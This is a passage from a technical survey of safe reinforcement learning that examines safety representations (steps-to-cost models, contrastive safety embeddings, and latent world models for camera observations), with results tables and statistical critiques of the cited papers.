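| Pen: failures | 6667 ± 363 | 4797 ± 931 | 6629 ± 445 | 5311 ± 741 |
| Driving: success rate | 0.088 ± 0.1 | 0.47 ± 0.34 | 0.076 ± 0.17 | 0.12 ± 0.29 |
| Driving: total cost | 2715 ± 366 | 1997 ± 151 | 2471 ± 1326 | 2001 ± 1014 |
| PointGoal1: return | 6.25 ± 3.28 | 11.63 ± 2.28 | 2.96 ± 2.61 | 7.31 ± 2.85 |
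| PointGoal1: cost rate × 100 | 1.61 ± 0.12 | 1.49 ± 0.03 | 1.09 ± 0.02 | 1.07 ± 0.02 |
| PointButton1: return | 0.91 ± 0.70 | 2.21 ± 1.16 | 0.15 ± 0.73 | 1.38 ± 1.19 |
| PointButton1: cost rate × 100 | 1.64 ± 0.06 | 1.53 ± 0.05 | 1.13 ± 0.06 | 1.08 ± 0.02 |

CPO improves on every measure. If the deviations are standard deviations over the five seeds, each of the eight improvements is more than twice its standard error. The 28 percent drop in pen failures is the clearest, at about four standard errors. The driving result is much less dependable for any one agent, since a success rate of 0.47 with a deviation of 0.34 means that some of the five agents drove well while others rarely succeeded.

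On PointGoal1, the agent gains mostly in reward. Its return nearly doubles from plain CPO's 6.25 (6.45 in another of the paper's tables), while its cost rate falls by only 7.5 percent, from 1.61 to 1.49. Mani and colleagues report a 19.67 percent fall, which matches the drop in the excess over the limit. The limit of 10 violations per episode is 1.00 in the table's units, so the excess falls from 0.61 to 0.49. On both Safety Gym tasks, all eight agents, with or without SRPL, exceeded the limit on average over training.

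With TRPO-PID, only the drop in pen failures and the higher return on PointGoal1 exceed two standard errors. SRPL raises the driving success of CRPO, which alternates between reward and cost updates, from 0.22 to 0.53, but barely changes its total cost, from 2966 to 2889. SauteRL, which gives the policy its remaining cost allowance as an input, has a negative return on PointButton1 with or without SRPL. Still, the SRPL version has the better mean in all 32 comparisons (four algorithms on eight measures each), which would be very unlikely if SRPL had no effect.

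Results on three simulated walking robots, where a fall counts as a failure, were more mixed. On the four-legged Ant, SRPL gave CPO a higher return with only slightly fewer falls, and gave CRPO fewer falls with about the same return. Mani and colleagues claim only a consistent improvement there in either safety or efficiency.

An agent can reduce its failures by attempting less, so they also varied how strictly CPO enforced safety on the pen task and on Ant, and plotted total cost during training against final return for each setting. SRPL gave a better trade-off between cost and return, and its advantage grew as the safety requirement tightened. Cen and colleagues found the same pattern for FCSRL under tight cost limits.

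### Learning from past policies

Several features of SRPL could explain its gains over CPO, which already has a cost critic. Mani and colleagues compared three kinds of extra input for the policy:

| Extra input | Training data | Effect on CPO |
|---|---|---|
| Expected likelihood of a violation, a single number | Current policy | No improvement |
| Distribution over steps to a violation | Current policy | Some improvement |
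| Distribution over steps to a violation (SRPL) | Current and earlier policies | Largest improvement |

A proposed explanation for why a single risk estimate fails is that the cost critic already captures the same information. A distribution over the steps left before a violation adds information about timing, which a policy can use. A robot likely to commit a violation in 4 steps has to turn at once, while one with the same risk in 60 steps can keep heading for its target.

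The paper gives two reasons why old data helps. Earlier policies visited more of the environment, so the model has examples from places near hazards that the current policy now avoids. The predictions also change less from one policy update to the next, which gives the policy a steadier input. The comparison doesn't include a model that predicts a single number and is trained on data from all past policies, so it can't show how much predicting a distribution would add when both use the same old data.

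Old data can also make the model too pessimistic, and probably do in FCSRL's off-policy version. Suppose early policies hit a hazard on 80 percent of their trips through a narrow passage, and the current policy does so on 5 percent. If the stored data contain equal numbers of trips from the early and current policies, the model learns a risk of 42.5 percent. If early policies instead moved through the passage slowly and safely, and the current one moves fast, the stored labels understate the danger.

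Mani and colleagues describe their representation as a property of the state. Their example is driving in the wrong lane, which is unsafe under any policy, but how soon a collision follows depends on whether the driver steers back. *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees* (2026) makes this dependence on the policy explicit by separating states that satisfy the constraints now from states that will keep satisfying them under a given policy. The second set can change whenever the policy does, even if the environment does not.

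SRPL limits the problem with a fixed-size buffer that discards the oldest experience first. A larger buffer covers more of the environment but reflects the current policy less closely. Outdated predictions should also do less harm in SRPL than in a critic that blocks actions, because the policy can learn that a predicted risk of 42.5 percent is acceptable in that passage. The policy then has to adjust again as the old trips leave the buffer and the predicted risk falls.

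Off-policy algorithms update the policy very often, and training became unstable when the steps-to-cost model changed as quickly. Mani and colleagues therefore update the model much less often with these algorithms. With the less frequent updates, SRPL improved the sample efficiency of both off-policy algorithms they tried, CVPO and an agent with a conservative safety critic.

### Reusing the model on another task

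If the steps-to-cost model captures something general about danger, it should remain useful when the task changes. Mani and colleagues trained it on PointButton1 and transferred it to PointGoal1. Observations in the two tasks normally differ in length because each kind of object has its own lidar readings, so the researchers merged the readings into one lidar that gives the distance to the nearest object in each direction and that object's type.

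In the first transfer experiment, only the steps-to-cost model was transferred, and a new CPO policy was trained from scratch. With the model frozen, the agent learned faster and met the cost limit sooner than plain CPO. However, its final performance was lower than that of an SRPL agent whose model was trained on PointGoal1 from the start, because the two tasks differ in where costs arise. Fine-tuning the transferred model on PointGoal1 closed this gap, and the agent still met the limit sooner than the SRPL agent without a transferred model.

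When they also transferred the policy, adding the frozen model made learning considerably more efficient than transferring the policy alone, and fine-tuning further improved efficiency and constraint satisfaction. A frozen model from PointButton1, where the cost limit was 10, also helped on PointGoal1 under other limits. This fits the design, because the labels depend on when violations happen rather than on how many the designer allows.

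The experiment is a fairly easy test of transfer. Both tasks use the same robot and contain the same kind of hazard, and the model moved from PointButton1, which also has gremlins and wrong buttons, to PointGoal1, which has neither. Transfer in the other direction would require the model to recognise dangers it had never encountered.

### Driving in recorded traffic

Keswani and Bhattacharyya tested SRPL on real traffic scenes from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset and NuPlan. They replayed the scenes in the MetaDrive simulator, where other vehicles reacted to the agent. Each dataset supplied 5,000 scenes for training and 1,000 for evaluation. The agent received a vector of lidar-like distance readings, road boundaries, its own motion and 10 points along its route. Each collision or departure from the road added 2 to the cost.

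They trained five on-policy algorithms with and without SRPL for 3.84 million steps, with four seeds. The algorithms were CPO, TRPO-PID, PPO-Lagrangian, OnCRPO (an online version of CRPO) and P3O, which adds a penalty for excess cost to PPO's objective. The steps-to-cost model had a 60-step horizon divided into 2-step bins. Each cell below gives the result without SRPL, then with it. A star marks a difference that they report as statistically significant, whether a gain or a loss.

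| Algorithm | Waymo: success | Waymo: cost per scene | NuPlan: success | NuPlan: cost per scene |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | 0.88 → 0.82* | 2.00 → 1.52* | 0.79 → 0.78 | 3.26 → 1.33 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.81 → 0.90* | 2.03 → 1.54* | 0.72 → 0.66* | 1.57 → 1.15* |
| TRPO-PID | 0.67 → 0.92* | 1.15 → 1.22 | 0.52 → 0.71* | 2.49 → 5.17* |
| OnCRPO | 0.82 → 0.83 | 2.61 → 1.60* | 0.92 → 0.74* | 1.56 → 3.52 |
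| P3O | 0.89 → 0.93 | 1.96 → 1.25* | 0.78 → 0.85* | 3.24 → 2.75* |

SRPL improves both success and cost in four of the ten pairs of algorithm and dataset: PPO-Lagrangian, OnCRPO and P3O on Waymo, and P3O on NuPlan. In five others it improves one and worsens the other, and for OnCRPO on NuPlan it worsens both. TRPO-PID reaches its destination more often on NuPlan with SRPL, but its cost more than doubles. CPO has a lower success rate and a lower cost with SRPL on both datasets, although it benefited on every measure in the experiments of Mani and colleagues. Keswani and Bhattacharyya suspect that the predicted risks and CPO's small, constrained updates together make it too conservative in complex traffic.

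All of these agents are far from driving safely. The best one on Waymo, P3O with SRPL, left the road in 9 percent of the scenes. Its cost was 1.25, compared with 0.16 when the simulator replays the recorded human driving.

Keswani and Bhattacharyya report effect sizes of 0.65 to 0.86 for the improvements in success and 0.70 to 0.83 for those in cost, across tests on familiar and unfamiliar data. They compute the effect size as $r = |z|/\sqrt{n}$, where $z$ is the statistic of a Wilcoxon signed-rank test on paired scenes and $n$ is the number of pairs. They call values of 0.5 or more large. The values for success do not fit this formula. For example, PPO-Lagrangian's success rate on Waymo rises from 0.81 to 0.90 over 1,000 scenes. The effect size is largest if 90 scenes change from failure to success and none change back, which gives $z = \sqrt{90} \approx 9.5$ and $r \approx 0.30$, but the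 reported value is 0.85. A value that high would be possible if $n$ counted only the scenes where the two agents' outcomes differ. The success rates are therefore a better guide to the size of the gain.

The significance tests also compare results across scenes rather than training runs, so they can show that one set of trained agents drives differently from another, but not that SRPL would help again after retraining. The reported deviations measure spread across scenes, so the variation between the four seeds is unknown.

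Keswani and Bhattacharyya also tested each agent on the dataset it had not been trained on. SRPL improved both success and cost in only two of ten cases: CPO and TRPO-PID, each trained on Waymo and tested on NuPlan. For CPO, success rose from 0.79 to 0.83 and cost fell from 2.13 to 0.86. In most of the other cases, one measure improved while the other worsened. For P3O trained on Waymo, for example, cost on NuPlan fell from 3.23 to 1.79, but success fell from 0.75 to 0.56. As they acknowledge, SRPL helps agents generalise only for some algorithms and measures. They recommend OnCRPO without SRPL for a designer who cares most about reaching the destination.

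SRPL's benefit was clearer with sensor noise. Agents trained on Waymo were tested with Gaussian noise added to their lidar readings, using 500 scenes at each noise level. Plain CPO's cost rose from about 2 to more than 10 even at fairly low noise levels, while the cost of CPO with SRPL stayed below 3 throughout. With SRPL, the agent's steering and acceleration also varied less between clean and noisy versions of the same observation. This is somewhat surprising because the steps-to-cost model reads the same noisy lidar. One possible reason is that the model's output, a distribution over coarse time bins, changes less than the readings do. Real rain or glare does not act like independent Gaussian noise, and the paper lists more realistic disturbances as future work.

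### Dangers that the labels miss

A steps-to-cost model treats a state as safe if any violation lies beyond its horizon. Mani and colleagues give the example of a long single-way track that ends in an unsafe state. An agent that enters the track is already in serious danger, but the violation is too many steps away to affect the label. They consider such situations atypical for most physical robots. The feasibility score has no cut-off, but it is also small for distant violations.

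A longer horizon would cover more of these cases, but it needs either more bins or wider ones. In their driving simulator, success and total cost improved as the horizon grew to about 50 steps, then levelled off with a slight decline that they attribute to the longer input. Narrower bins also gave better results. These tests cover only one environment, where an agent can often avoid a collision by braking or changing lanes shortly before it, so they don't show what horizon a task with slower, irreversible dangers would need.

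The end of an episode causes a similar error. In the labelled example above, steps 10 and 11 count as safe for 8 steps, although the recording stops almost at once. Survival analysis, the branch of statistics that studies the time until an event, calls a case censored if observation ended before the event happened. *Survival Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a loss with a separate term for censored cases to learn how many steps an agent needs to reach a goal, and *ChronoSRL* (2026) uses the same model. Neither paper tests safety, but the idea would carry over. At step 10, the recording rules out only a violation within the next two steps, counting the current one. With the output $(0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4)$, SRPL's label gives a loss of $-\ln 0.4 \approx 0.92$ and raises the probability of the last bin. A censored label would give $-\ln 0.9 \approx 0.11$ and only lower the probability of the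 first bin. In Safety Gym, this affects at most the last 80 of 1,000 steps, but it would matter more in tasks with short episodes.

The labels also don't reflect how bad a violation is, a limitation Mani and colleagues attribute to most safe reinforcement learning methods. Assigning larger costs to worse harms wouldn't change this, because the label depends only on whether the cost is above zero. The cost critic could learn the difference from graded costs, but the driving study has none, assigning a cost of 2 both to hitting a pedestrian and to drifting off an empty road.

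## Can an encoder learn safety by contrasting safe and unsafe states?

Contrastive methods with safety labels train the encoder to keep safe and unsafe examples apart. This target is coarser than that of a steps-to-cost model, which sorts states by how soon a violation follows. The agent can use distances between the resulting embeddings to decide which actions to check or block.

### A loss with a margin

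The usual loss takes two examples with embeddings $z_i$ and $z_j$ at distance $d = \lVert z_i - z_j \rVert$. The label $y$ is 1 if both are safe or both are unsafe, and 0 for a mixed pair:

$$\ell = y\,d^2 + (1-y)\max(0,\ m - d^2)$$

With the margin $m = 10$, a mixed pair at squared distance 4 adds 6 to the loss, so training pushes the two embeddings apart. A mixed pair at squared distance 12 adds nothing, so training doesn't move it. Two safe states at squared distance 4 add 4, and training pulls them together until they coincide. InfoNCE only requires the right candidate to score higher than the others, whereas this loss sets an absolute distance on which a later threshold can be based.

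For a pair of one safe and one unsafe state inside the margin, the gradient is $-2(z_i - z_j)$. This is zero when the two embeddings are equal, even though the loss is then at its highest, so this loss would not correct an encoder that mapped every state to the same point. Adding a reconstruction loss can correct it, because a decoder cannot rebuild different observations from the same embedding.

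### Checking actions only near known dangers

*Enhance Exploration in Safe Reinforcement Learning with Contrastive Representation Learning* (Doan, Le and Ta, 2025) uses this loss to relax an over-cautious safety check. The check is a domain prior, a network trained on related tasks to recognize unsafe actions. It wrongly flags many safe actions, so the agent never tries some of them. If the only reward is at a distant goal, the agent may never reach it.

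The encoder is part of an autoencoder trained on both reconstruction and the contrastive loss. The agent keeps a buffer of 100 embeddings of unsafe states. It draws 10 of them and computes their mean distance from the embedding of the current state. If the mean is below 2.5, the prior checks the proposed action. Otherwise the agent acts unchecked, so the prior's false alarms no longer restrict it in states that look safe.

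The threshold applies to distances, while the margin applies to squared distances. A margin of 10 corresponds to a distance of $\sqrt{10} \approx 3.16$, so a safe state that meets the margin against all 10 unsafe embeddings does not trigger the check. A safe state at a squared distance of 4 from all of them has a mean distance of 2 and triggers the check.

Averaging the distances to unsafe embeddings can make the agent miss a danger. If five unsafe embeddings lie at distance 0.5 and the other five at distance 5, the mean is 2.75 and the agent skips the check, even though the state closely resembles five known unsafe states. The contrastive loss makes this less likely by pulling all unsafe states together, but testing the smallest distance would be more cautious.

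Doan and colleagues tested the method with three seeds on each of three lava tasks in MiniGrid, a suite of small grid worlds. Their agent reached goals that the agent with only the domain prior never reached. It committed more violations than that baseline but fewer than agents without a safety mechanism.

A test this small can show that the mechanism works in principle, but it cannot measure the size of the effect. Even if all three runs of one method beat all three runs of another, chance alone would produce that order once in 20 times. The tasks are also a weak test of performance on unfamiliar maps, because the prior's training tasks included two of the three test maps. Any rule that sometimes skips the check would allow more exploration and add violations, so a comparison with an agent that skips it equally often at random would show how much the embedding contributes.

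The danger can be computed exactly in grids of this size. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a tool that automatically generates a model of a MiniGrid lava task and computes the lowest achievable probability of ever entering the lava. Comparing the distance test with these probabilities in each cell would test the embedding directly.

### A shield built from crashes

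*Safe Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments via Adaptive Shielding* (Bethell, Gerasimou and colleagues, 2024) uses the same loss to build a shield, a module that replaces actions it classifies as unsafe. The method, ADVICE, uses an autoencoder to compress the observation and action together into two numbers.

ADVICE takes its labels from 1,000 initial episodes without a shield. An observation-action pair counts as safe if it is the first of its episode or completes part or all of the task, and as unsafe if it leads directly to a crash that ends the episode. ADVICE treats all other steps as inconclusive and drops them. It then combines the labelled examples into similar and dissimilar pairs. For instance, 1,200 safe and 300 unsafe examples would give about 1.12 million pairs, 32 percent of them dissimilar.

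Once the shield is active, it encodes each proposed action with the current observation and finds the five nearest labelled examples. The action passes if at least $k$ of them are safe, where $k$ starts at 4. If the action fails, the shield tries a grid of alternatives and picks the one with the highest predicted reward among those that pass. If none passes, the agent takes its original action.

The shield adjusts $k$ between 3 and 5. After each episode, it compares the crash rate over the last 3 episodes, $\mu_r$, with the rate over the last 25, $\mu_d$. With $\sigma_d = \sqrt{\mu_d(1-\mu_d)}$, it raises $k$ by one if $\mu_r > \mu_d + \sigma_d$ and lowers it by one if $\mu_r < \mu_d - \sigma_d$. For example, if 5 of the last 25 episodes ended in crashes, $\mu_d = 0.2$ and $\sigma_d = 0.4$, so two crashes in the last 3 episodes make the shield stricter.

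The lower threshold in this example is $-0.2$, which no crash rate can fall below. As printed, the rule can relax the shield only if more than half of the last 25 episodes ended in a crash. But in an example run in the paper, $k$ falls when the recent rate equals the lower threshold, so the code may treat negative thresholds as zero. The window lengths mattered little. Across six combinations, mean violations ranged from 50.2 to 57.9, with deviations of 5 to 10.

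### What the reported halving measures

Bethell and colleagues report about 50 percent fewer violations than earlier methods for safe exploration. The baselines included two Lagrangian methods and a conservative safety critic. All methods built on DDPG, an off-policy algorithm for continuous actions. The experiments used the Car robot on four Safety-Gymnasium tasks in which a collision ends the episode, with five runs per method.

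The main plots cover episodes 1,000 to 2,000 and reset every method's count to zero at episode 1,000, when the ADVICE shield switches on. The headline figure therefore excludes crashes from the unshielded phase of training. Suppose a rival method crashes in 100 of every 1,000 episodes, and ADVICE does the same until its shield reduces the number to 50. The plots would show a 50 percent reduction, but over all 2,000 episodes ADVICE would have 150 crashes to the rival's 200, a reduction of 25 percent.

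Bethell and colleagues discuss this cold start and plot the full curves in an appendix. Switching the shield on earlier means fewer crashes beforehand, but also fewer examples for the autoencoder and a smaller reduction afterwards. In a transfer test, they trained the shield on a task with randomly placed obstacles and used it from the first episode of a task with a fixed wall of obstacles. It reduced violations by more than half over 1,000 episodes. This is better evidence for a designer who can let the earlier crashes happen in a simulator.

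None of these experiments isolates the effect of the contrastive loss. A shield that searched for neighbours among raw observations, or used an autoencoder trained only on reconstruction, might work as well. One comparison method, a tabular shield, has no learned embedding and blocks actions that match recorded crashes. It never intervened during training because an exact match across about 32 rounded sensor values and the action almost never occurs.

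ADVICE also earned less reward because its agent took longer routes around obstacles. Doubling the episode length to 2,000 steps brought its reward close to that of the other methods. A training run took 12 to 24 hours, compared with 3 to 5 for the others. In a variant where hazards add a cost instead of ending the episode, ADVICE had the lowest average cost according to the main text, but was on par with cost-based methods according to the appendix.

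Bethell and colleagues also derive an upper bound of $\exp(-\delta^2/2\sigma^2)$ on the probability that ADVICE misclassifies a new example. Here $\delta$ is the smallest distance between a safe and an unsafe training embedding, and $\sigma$ is the size of the noise. The proof assumes that a new safe example lies closer to the safe group than to the unsafe group by about $\delta$. An example halfway between the groups doesn't meet this assumption, and the inconclusive steps left out of training could easily fall there.

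### Where the labels come from

A crash is clearly unsafe, but it is hard to say when a step is safe. The rule in ADVICE counts a first step as safe even if it sends the robot towards an obstacle. It doesn't label the steps just before a crash, when a fast robot may no longer be able to stop.

Zhang and Guo (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Contrastive Risk Prediction*, avoid the need for safe labels. Their classifier $F$ learns to tell observation-action pairs that lead to a violation from pairs drawn at random from all experience, safe or not. With $u$ for "leads to a violation", the ideal classifier and the risk derived from it are

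$$F(s,a) = \frac{p(s,a \mid u)\,P(u)}{p(s,a \mid u)\,P(u) + p(s,a)}, \qquad P(u \mid s,a) = \frac{F(s,a)}{1 - F(s,a)}$$

An output of 0.2 therefore means a risk of 0.25. The agent subtracts a multiple of the risk from its reward and ends the episode when the risk exceeds 0.9. The pseudocode uses only the last pairs before each violation as unsafe examples, so the classifier would mostly learn to recognise immediate danger.

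Zhang and Guo tested the method on four simulated walking robots with three runs each, counting falls as violations. It earned far more reward for a given number of violations than two methods based on Lagrangian penalties, and roughly matched SMBPO, which uses a learned model of the environment. Some of the benefit may come from ending episodes early, which prevents falls in a simulator but would require a safe way to stop a real robot.

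Labels can also cover whole trajectories. *OSIL* (Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran, 2026) learns from recorded behaviour without costs or rewards for single steps, using a few trajectories known to be unsafe and many others of varying, unknown safety. A contrastive loss pulls together steps from the same short stretch of a trajectory. A second loss trains a cost model to assign a higher total cost to an unsafe trajectory than to one from the mixed set. If the predicted totals are 3 for the unsafe trajectory and 1 for the other, the modelled probability of this order is 0.88 and the loss is 0.13.

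Burnwal and colleagues tested their method with and without its contrastive loss, an ablation that ADVICE lacks. Over six tasks with five seeds, the loss lowered the final policy's cost without reducing its reward, except on Swimmer-Velocity, where it didn't help. But this loss groups steps by time, not by safety, so the result doesn't show that contrasting safe with unsafe states helps. The method also needs enough unsafe examples. On one navigation task, performance declined gradually as the number of unsafe trajectories fell from 50 to 5.

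### When unsafe examples are rare

If an agent violates a safety constraint on 2.5 percent of its steps and labels every step, about 95 percent of randomly chosen pairs contain two safe states, 4.9 percent are mixed and 0.06 percent contain two unsafe states. Most of the margin loss then comes from pulling safe states together. ADVICE largely avoids this by dropping the inconclusive steps, so it learns nothing from them.

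*A Tale of Two Classes* (2025), a study of contrastive learning on data with one rare class, proposes a different remedy. It applies class labels only to the rare class. Each example of the common class has only an altered copy of itself as its positive match, as in CURL. This is meant to keep the common class from collapsing to a single point. For a safe agent, the method would pull unsafe states together while preserving differences among safe ones. However, it relies on altered copies, and altering a vector of sensor readings without changing its meaning is harder than cropping an image.

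Zhang and Guo's classifier is sensitive to the balance in another way, because its formula weights the unsafe examples by their overall frequency $P(u)$. Giving unsafe and random examples equal weight would inflate the estimated risk by a factor of $1/P(u)$. With $P(u) = 0.05$, a true risk of 0.04 would be estimated as 0.8.

### What a binary split discards

The margin loss reaches its minimum when all safe states share one embedding and all unsafe states share another, so the embedding records only whether a state is safe. In Mani and colleagues' Island Navigation experiment, for example, cells at distances 1 and 3 from the water would both count as safe, and the agent would lose the distinction that helped it cross the island. The feasibility score preserves such differences between safe states.

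Adding more classes recovers some of the lost detail. *RCG* (2025) trains an encoder for driving scenes with the labels safe, neutral and unsafe. It applies the contrastive loss to a projection of the embedding, so that the loss doesn't disrupt features needed to reconstruct trajectories. But the loss treats the labels as separate categories, so it doesn't require neutral scenes to lie between safe and unsafe ones.

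A binary label for whether an action leads straight to a crash depends only on the environment, so old examples stay correct as the policy changes. This is an advantage over graded labels such as feasibility scores and steps-to-cost, which depend on the policy.

*Arrive and Survive* (Li, Duan and colleagues, 2026) obtains a graded target from a binary failure signal. It builds on contrastive reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns to reach goals by treating states it later reached as positive examples. The standard method weights every trajectory equally, even if it ends in failure soon afterwards. *Arrive and Survive* weights each example by its survival mass, $1 - \gamma^L$, where $L$ is the number of steps left before failure. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the mass is 0.096 for 10 steps and 0.993 for 500, so an example 10 steps from failure counts about a tenth as much as one 500 steps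 away.

A small network also learns to predict each action's expected survival mass, and the policy adds the logarithm of this prediction to the action's score. When a violation ends the episode, the expected mass equals one minus the feasibility score. The method therefore learns nearly the same graded target as FCSRL, but uses it to choose actions rather than to shape an embedding.

Li and colleagues compared their method with Scaling-CRL, the same algorithm without the corrections, on 12 simulated navigation and walking tasks with five seeds. Robots trained with their method spent clearly more time at the goal on nine tasks and about as much on the other three. They also survived longer. Like the steps-to-cost labels, the method's training labels mark an episode that reaches the time limit as survival, even if the robot was about to fall.

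## What changes when the observations are images?

In the vector version of a Safety Gym task, the lidar already separates hazards from other objects. When the observations are camera images, the agent's encoder has to learn which pixels belong to a hazard.

An image encoder also has to compress much more. Hogewind and colleagues reduce each 64 by 64 colour image, which is 12,288 numbers, to a latent state of 232 numbers. The image encoder in FCSRL outputs 128.

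A forward-facing camera also does not capture much of the state. A hazard leaves the camera's view when the robot turns away, but the robot can still back into it. In PointPush1, the box blocks the view while the robot pushes it. The agent therefore needs a memory of earlier frames.

With images, the policy and critics usually receive only the embedding, whereas in the vector tasks FCSRL also gives them the raw observation. They therefore cannot use any information the encoder drops, whether about a hazard or about the target that earns the reward.

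### Cost-informed embeddings on three camera tasks

Cen and colleagues tested FCSRL on image versions of CarGoal1, PointButton1 and PointGoal2, using TD3-Lagrangian with five seeds. They compared it with CURL, which matches altered copies of the same image; SPR, which predicts future embeddings; and the value-consistent model, which predicts the cost value. All four methods used the same network structure.

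Neither of the embeddings trained without costs did well. On CarGoal1, the CURL agent's reward and cost were both near zero, as they would be for a robot that hardly moved. Cen and colleagues attribute this to CURL's objective, which doesn't involve prediction over time. The SPR agent exceeded the cost limit on PointButton1 and PointGoal2, so its multiplier rose during training and lowered its reward. Both agents with cost-informed embeddings earned more reward and controlled cost better, and FCSRL did best.

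The ablation of FCSRL's individual losses covers only vector tasks. The closest equivalent on images is the comparison with SPR, because FCSRL's dynamics loss resembles SPR's. With vector observations, removing the feasibility loss lowered the reward but left the mean cost near the limit. With images, the SPR agent, which had no cost-derived target, exceeded the cost limit on two of three tasks. The results may differ because the cost critic can still detect hazards from the raw observation when it is a vector, but not when it is an image.

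However, SPR may have been at a disadvantage, because Cen and colleagues trained it on unaugmented images and Schwarzer and colleagues designed it for augmented ones. Cen and colleagues also report the image results only as training curves, without final numbers. The value-consistent model did well too, so the curves are stronger evidence for cost-derived targets in general than for the feasibility score in particular.

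FCSRL trains its encoder without the reward, which also matters more with images. The encoder keeps the target's position only if doing so helps predict later embeddings or violations.

### Lidar, depth and colour images compared

SRPL can partly compensate when the policy's encoder drops a hazard. Its steps-to-cost model takes the image itself as input, so the prediction it adds to the policy's embedding can still reflect that hazard.

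Mani and colleagues trained CPO with and without SRPL on PointGoal1, using lidar, depth images or colour images. The last column gives the change in the cost rate, computed from the two means.

| Sensor | Return, CPO | Return, with SRPL | Cost rate × 100, CPO | Cost rate × 100, with SRPL | Change in cost rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lidar | 6.45 ± 2.91 | 11.63 ± 2.28 | 1.61 ± 0.12 | 1.49 ± 0.03 | −7% |
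| Depth | 3.78 ± 2.41 | 9.44 ± 3.86 | 1.91 ± 0.48 | 1.66 ± 0.10 | −13% |
| Colour | 2.54 ± 1.84 | 8.13 ± 4.46 | 2.00 ± 0.33 | 1.70 ± 0.37 | −15% |

The paper reports much larger reductions of about 20, 27 and 30 percent, which again match the drop in the excess over the limit of 1.00. Reading them as changes in the number of violations would overestimate the benefit by a factor of two or more.

Plain CPO gets a lower return and commits more violations as the observation grows from lidar to depth to colour. Mani and colleagues conclude that a learned safety representation becomes more important with larger observations. The representation raises return by nearly the same amount for every sensor (5.2, 5.7 and 5.6). The percentage gains seem to support their conclusion, but they grow from roughly 80 to 150 to 220 percent because plain CPO's return shrinks.

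The absolute reduction in cost rate grows from 0.12 with lidar to 0.30 with colour images. But if these runs used five seeds, like the main experiments, the reductions for depth and colour are only 1.1 and 1.3 times their standard errors, while the gains in return are all more than 2.5 times theirs. The clearer benefit of SRPL with images is therefore higher return. All six agents exceeded the limit on average over training.

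### Predicting the image, the reward and the cost

Safe SLAC, by Hogewind and colleagues, gives the agent a memory. It extends SLAC (stochastic latent actor-critic; Lee et al., 2020), which learns a model that infers a hidden state from the images and actions so far, and trains a SAC agent on that state.

The model produces each latent state in two ways. A transition network $p$ predicts $z_{t+1}$ from the previous state and action alone. An inference network $q$ also uses the new image $o_{t+1}$. Safe SLAC trains both networks, together with three prediction heads, on the loss

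$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{model}} = \mathbb{E}_q \sum_t \Big[ -\log p(o_{t+1} \mid z_{t+1}) - \log p(r_{t+1} \mid z_{t+1}) - \log p(c_{t+1} \mid z_{t+1}) + D_{\text{KL}}\big(q(z_{t+1} \mid o_{t+1}, z_t, a_t) \,\|\, p(z_{t+1} \mid z_t, a_t)\big) \Big]$$

The first three terms penalise errors in predicting the image, the reward and the cost from the latent state. The cost term, which is the addition to SLAC, treats the cost as a yes-or-no event, so its loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to what happened. The last term measures how much the state inferred with the new image differs from the state predicted without it.

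Because $z_{t+1}$ depends on $z_t$, the latent state can retain information about a hazard after it leaves the image. The training sequences are 10 steps long, and the robot performs each action twice, so each sequence covers 20 of an episode's 1,000 simulator steps. The loss provides little direct training signal for retaining this information any longer than that.

The cost term shapes the encoder but makes up little of the loss. If the agent violates the safety constraint on 2.5 percent of steps, always predicting that rate gives an average cost loss of about 0.117 per step, so even perfect cost prediction could reduce the loss by no more than that. The image term uses a Gaussian with a variance of 0.4, so an error of 0.05 on each of the 12,288 pixel values adds $12{,}288 \times 0.0025 / 0.8 \approx 38$ to the loss.

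Lee and colleagues found a small variance best for most environments, but Hogewind and colleagues got better results with a large one, which they attribute to the large differences between consecutive images in Safety Gym. A larger variance also reduces the weight of pixel errors relative to the reward and cost. With a variance of 0.1, the same pixel error would add about 154 to the loss. Hogewind and colleagues did not train the model without its cost term, so their results don't show how much that term improves the latent state.

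### The safety critic and the comparison with LAMBDA

Safe SLAC's safety critic $Q_c$ estimates future cost from the latent state and the action. It learns from the usual one-step bootstrap targets, with a discount factor of 0.995. The critic's loss doesn't update the latent model, so the encoder learns about cost only by predicting single-step costs, while FCSRL trains its encoder on violations further ahead. The policy is trained to increase $Q_r - \lambda Q_c$ plus a bonus for random actions.

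Earlier work on fully observed tasks set the multiplier $\lambda$ by comparing the safety critic's average estimate with the cost limit. When Hogewind and colleagues tried this with images, the estimates were so biased that the agent never learned a safe policy. They suggest partial observability as one of the causes. They instead adjust $\lambda$ using the total cost of each training episode. This keeps the critic's overall bias out of $\lambda$, but its errors about individual states still affect the policy's objective.

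The main comparison is with LAMBDA (As et al., 2022), whose model of the environment also predicts a binary cost. LAMBDA samples several models, then trains its reward critic on the best outcome among them and its cost critic on the worst. Both critics learn from imagined trajectories, whereas Safe SLAC uses a single model and trains its critics on recorded experience.

Hogewind and colleagues ran Safe SLAC on six Safety Gym tasks with a cost limit of 25 and three seeds, and took LAMBDA's results from its paper. Safe SLAC earned more reward than LAMBDA on PointGoal1 and CarGoal1 while staying within the limit. On PointGoal2, it needed about 40 percent more steps to match the result LAMBDA reached at 1 million steps. Safe SLAC kept improving up to 2 million steps, whereas LAMBDA's reward levelled off before 1 million.

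Neither method made much progress on PointPush1, although agents with lidar earned far more reward there. Hogewind and colleagues attribute this to the box blocking the camera's view. If they are right, neither agent's latent state retained enough information about the surroundings to compensate.

On DoggoGoal1, a Goal task for a four-legged robot, Safe SLAC earned much more reward than the other methods but slightly exceeded the limit. Tripling the multiplier's learning rate made the policy considerably safer but lowered its reward. The final policy's safety therefore depends partly on a setting unrelated to the latent state.

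The results show that a simpler method can compete with LAMBDA. It took about 10 hours for 1 million steps on PointGoal1, compared with 13 for LAMBDA on the same hardware. The results don't isolate the effect of the representation, because the two agents differ in their models, their critics and their use of imagined experience.

### From SafeDreamer to SafeDojo

SafeDreamer, which Huang, Ji and colleagues introduced in 2023, combines a world model with Lagrangian methods. *SafeDojo* (2026) groups it with earlier model-based methods that mostly rely on a predefined numerical cost. In methods of this kind, the cost affects the embedding only if a cost predictor's loss is used to train the encoder, as in Safe SLAC. Training a critic on finished embeddings does not change them.

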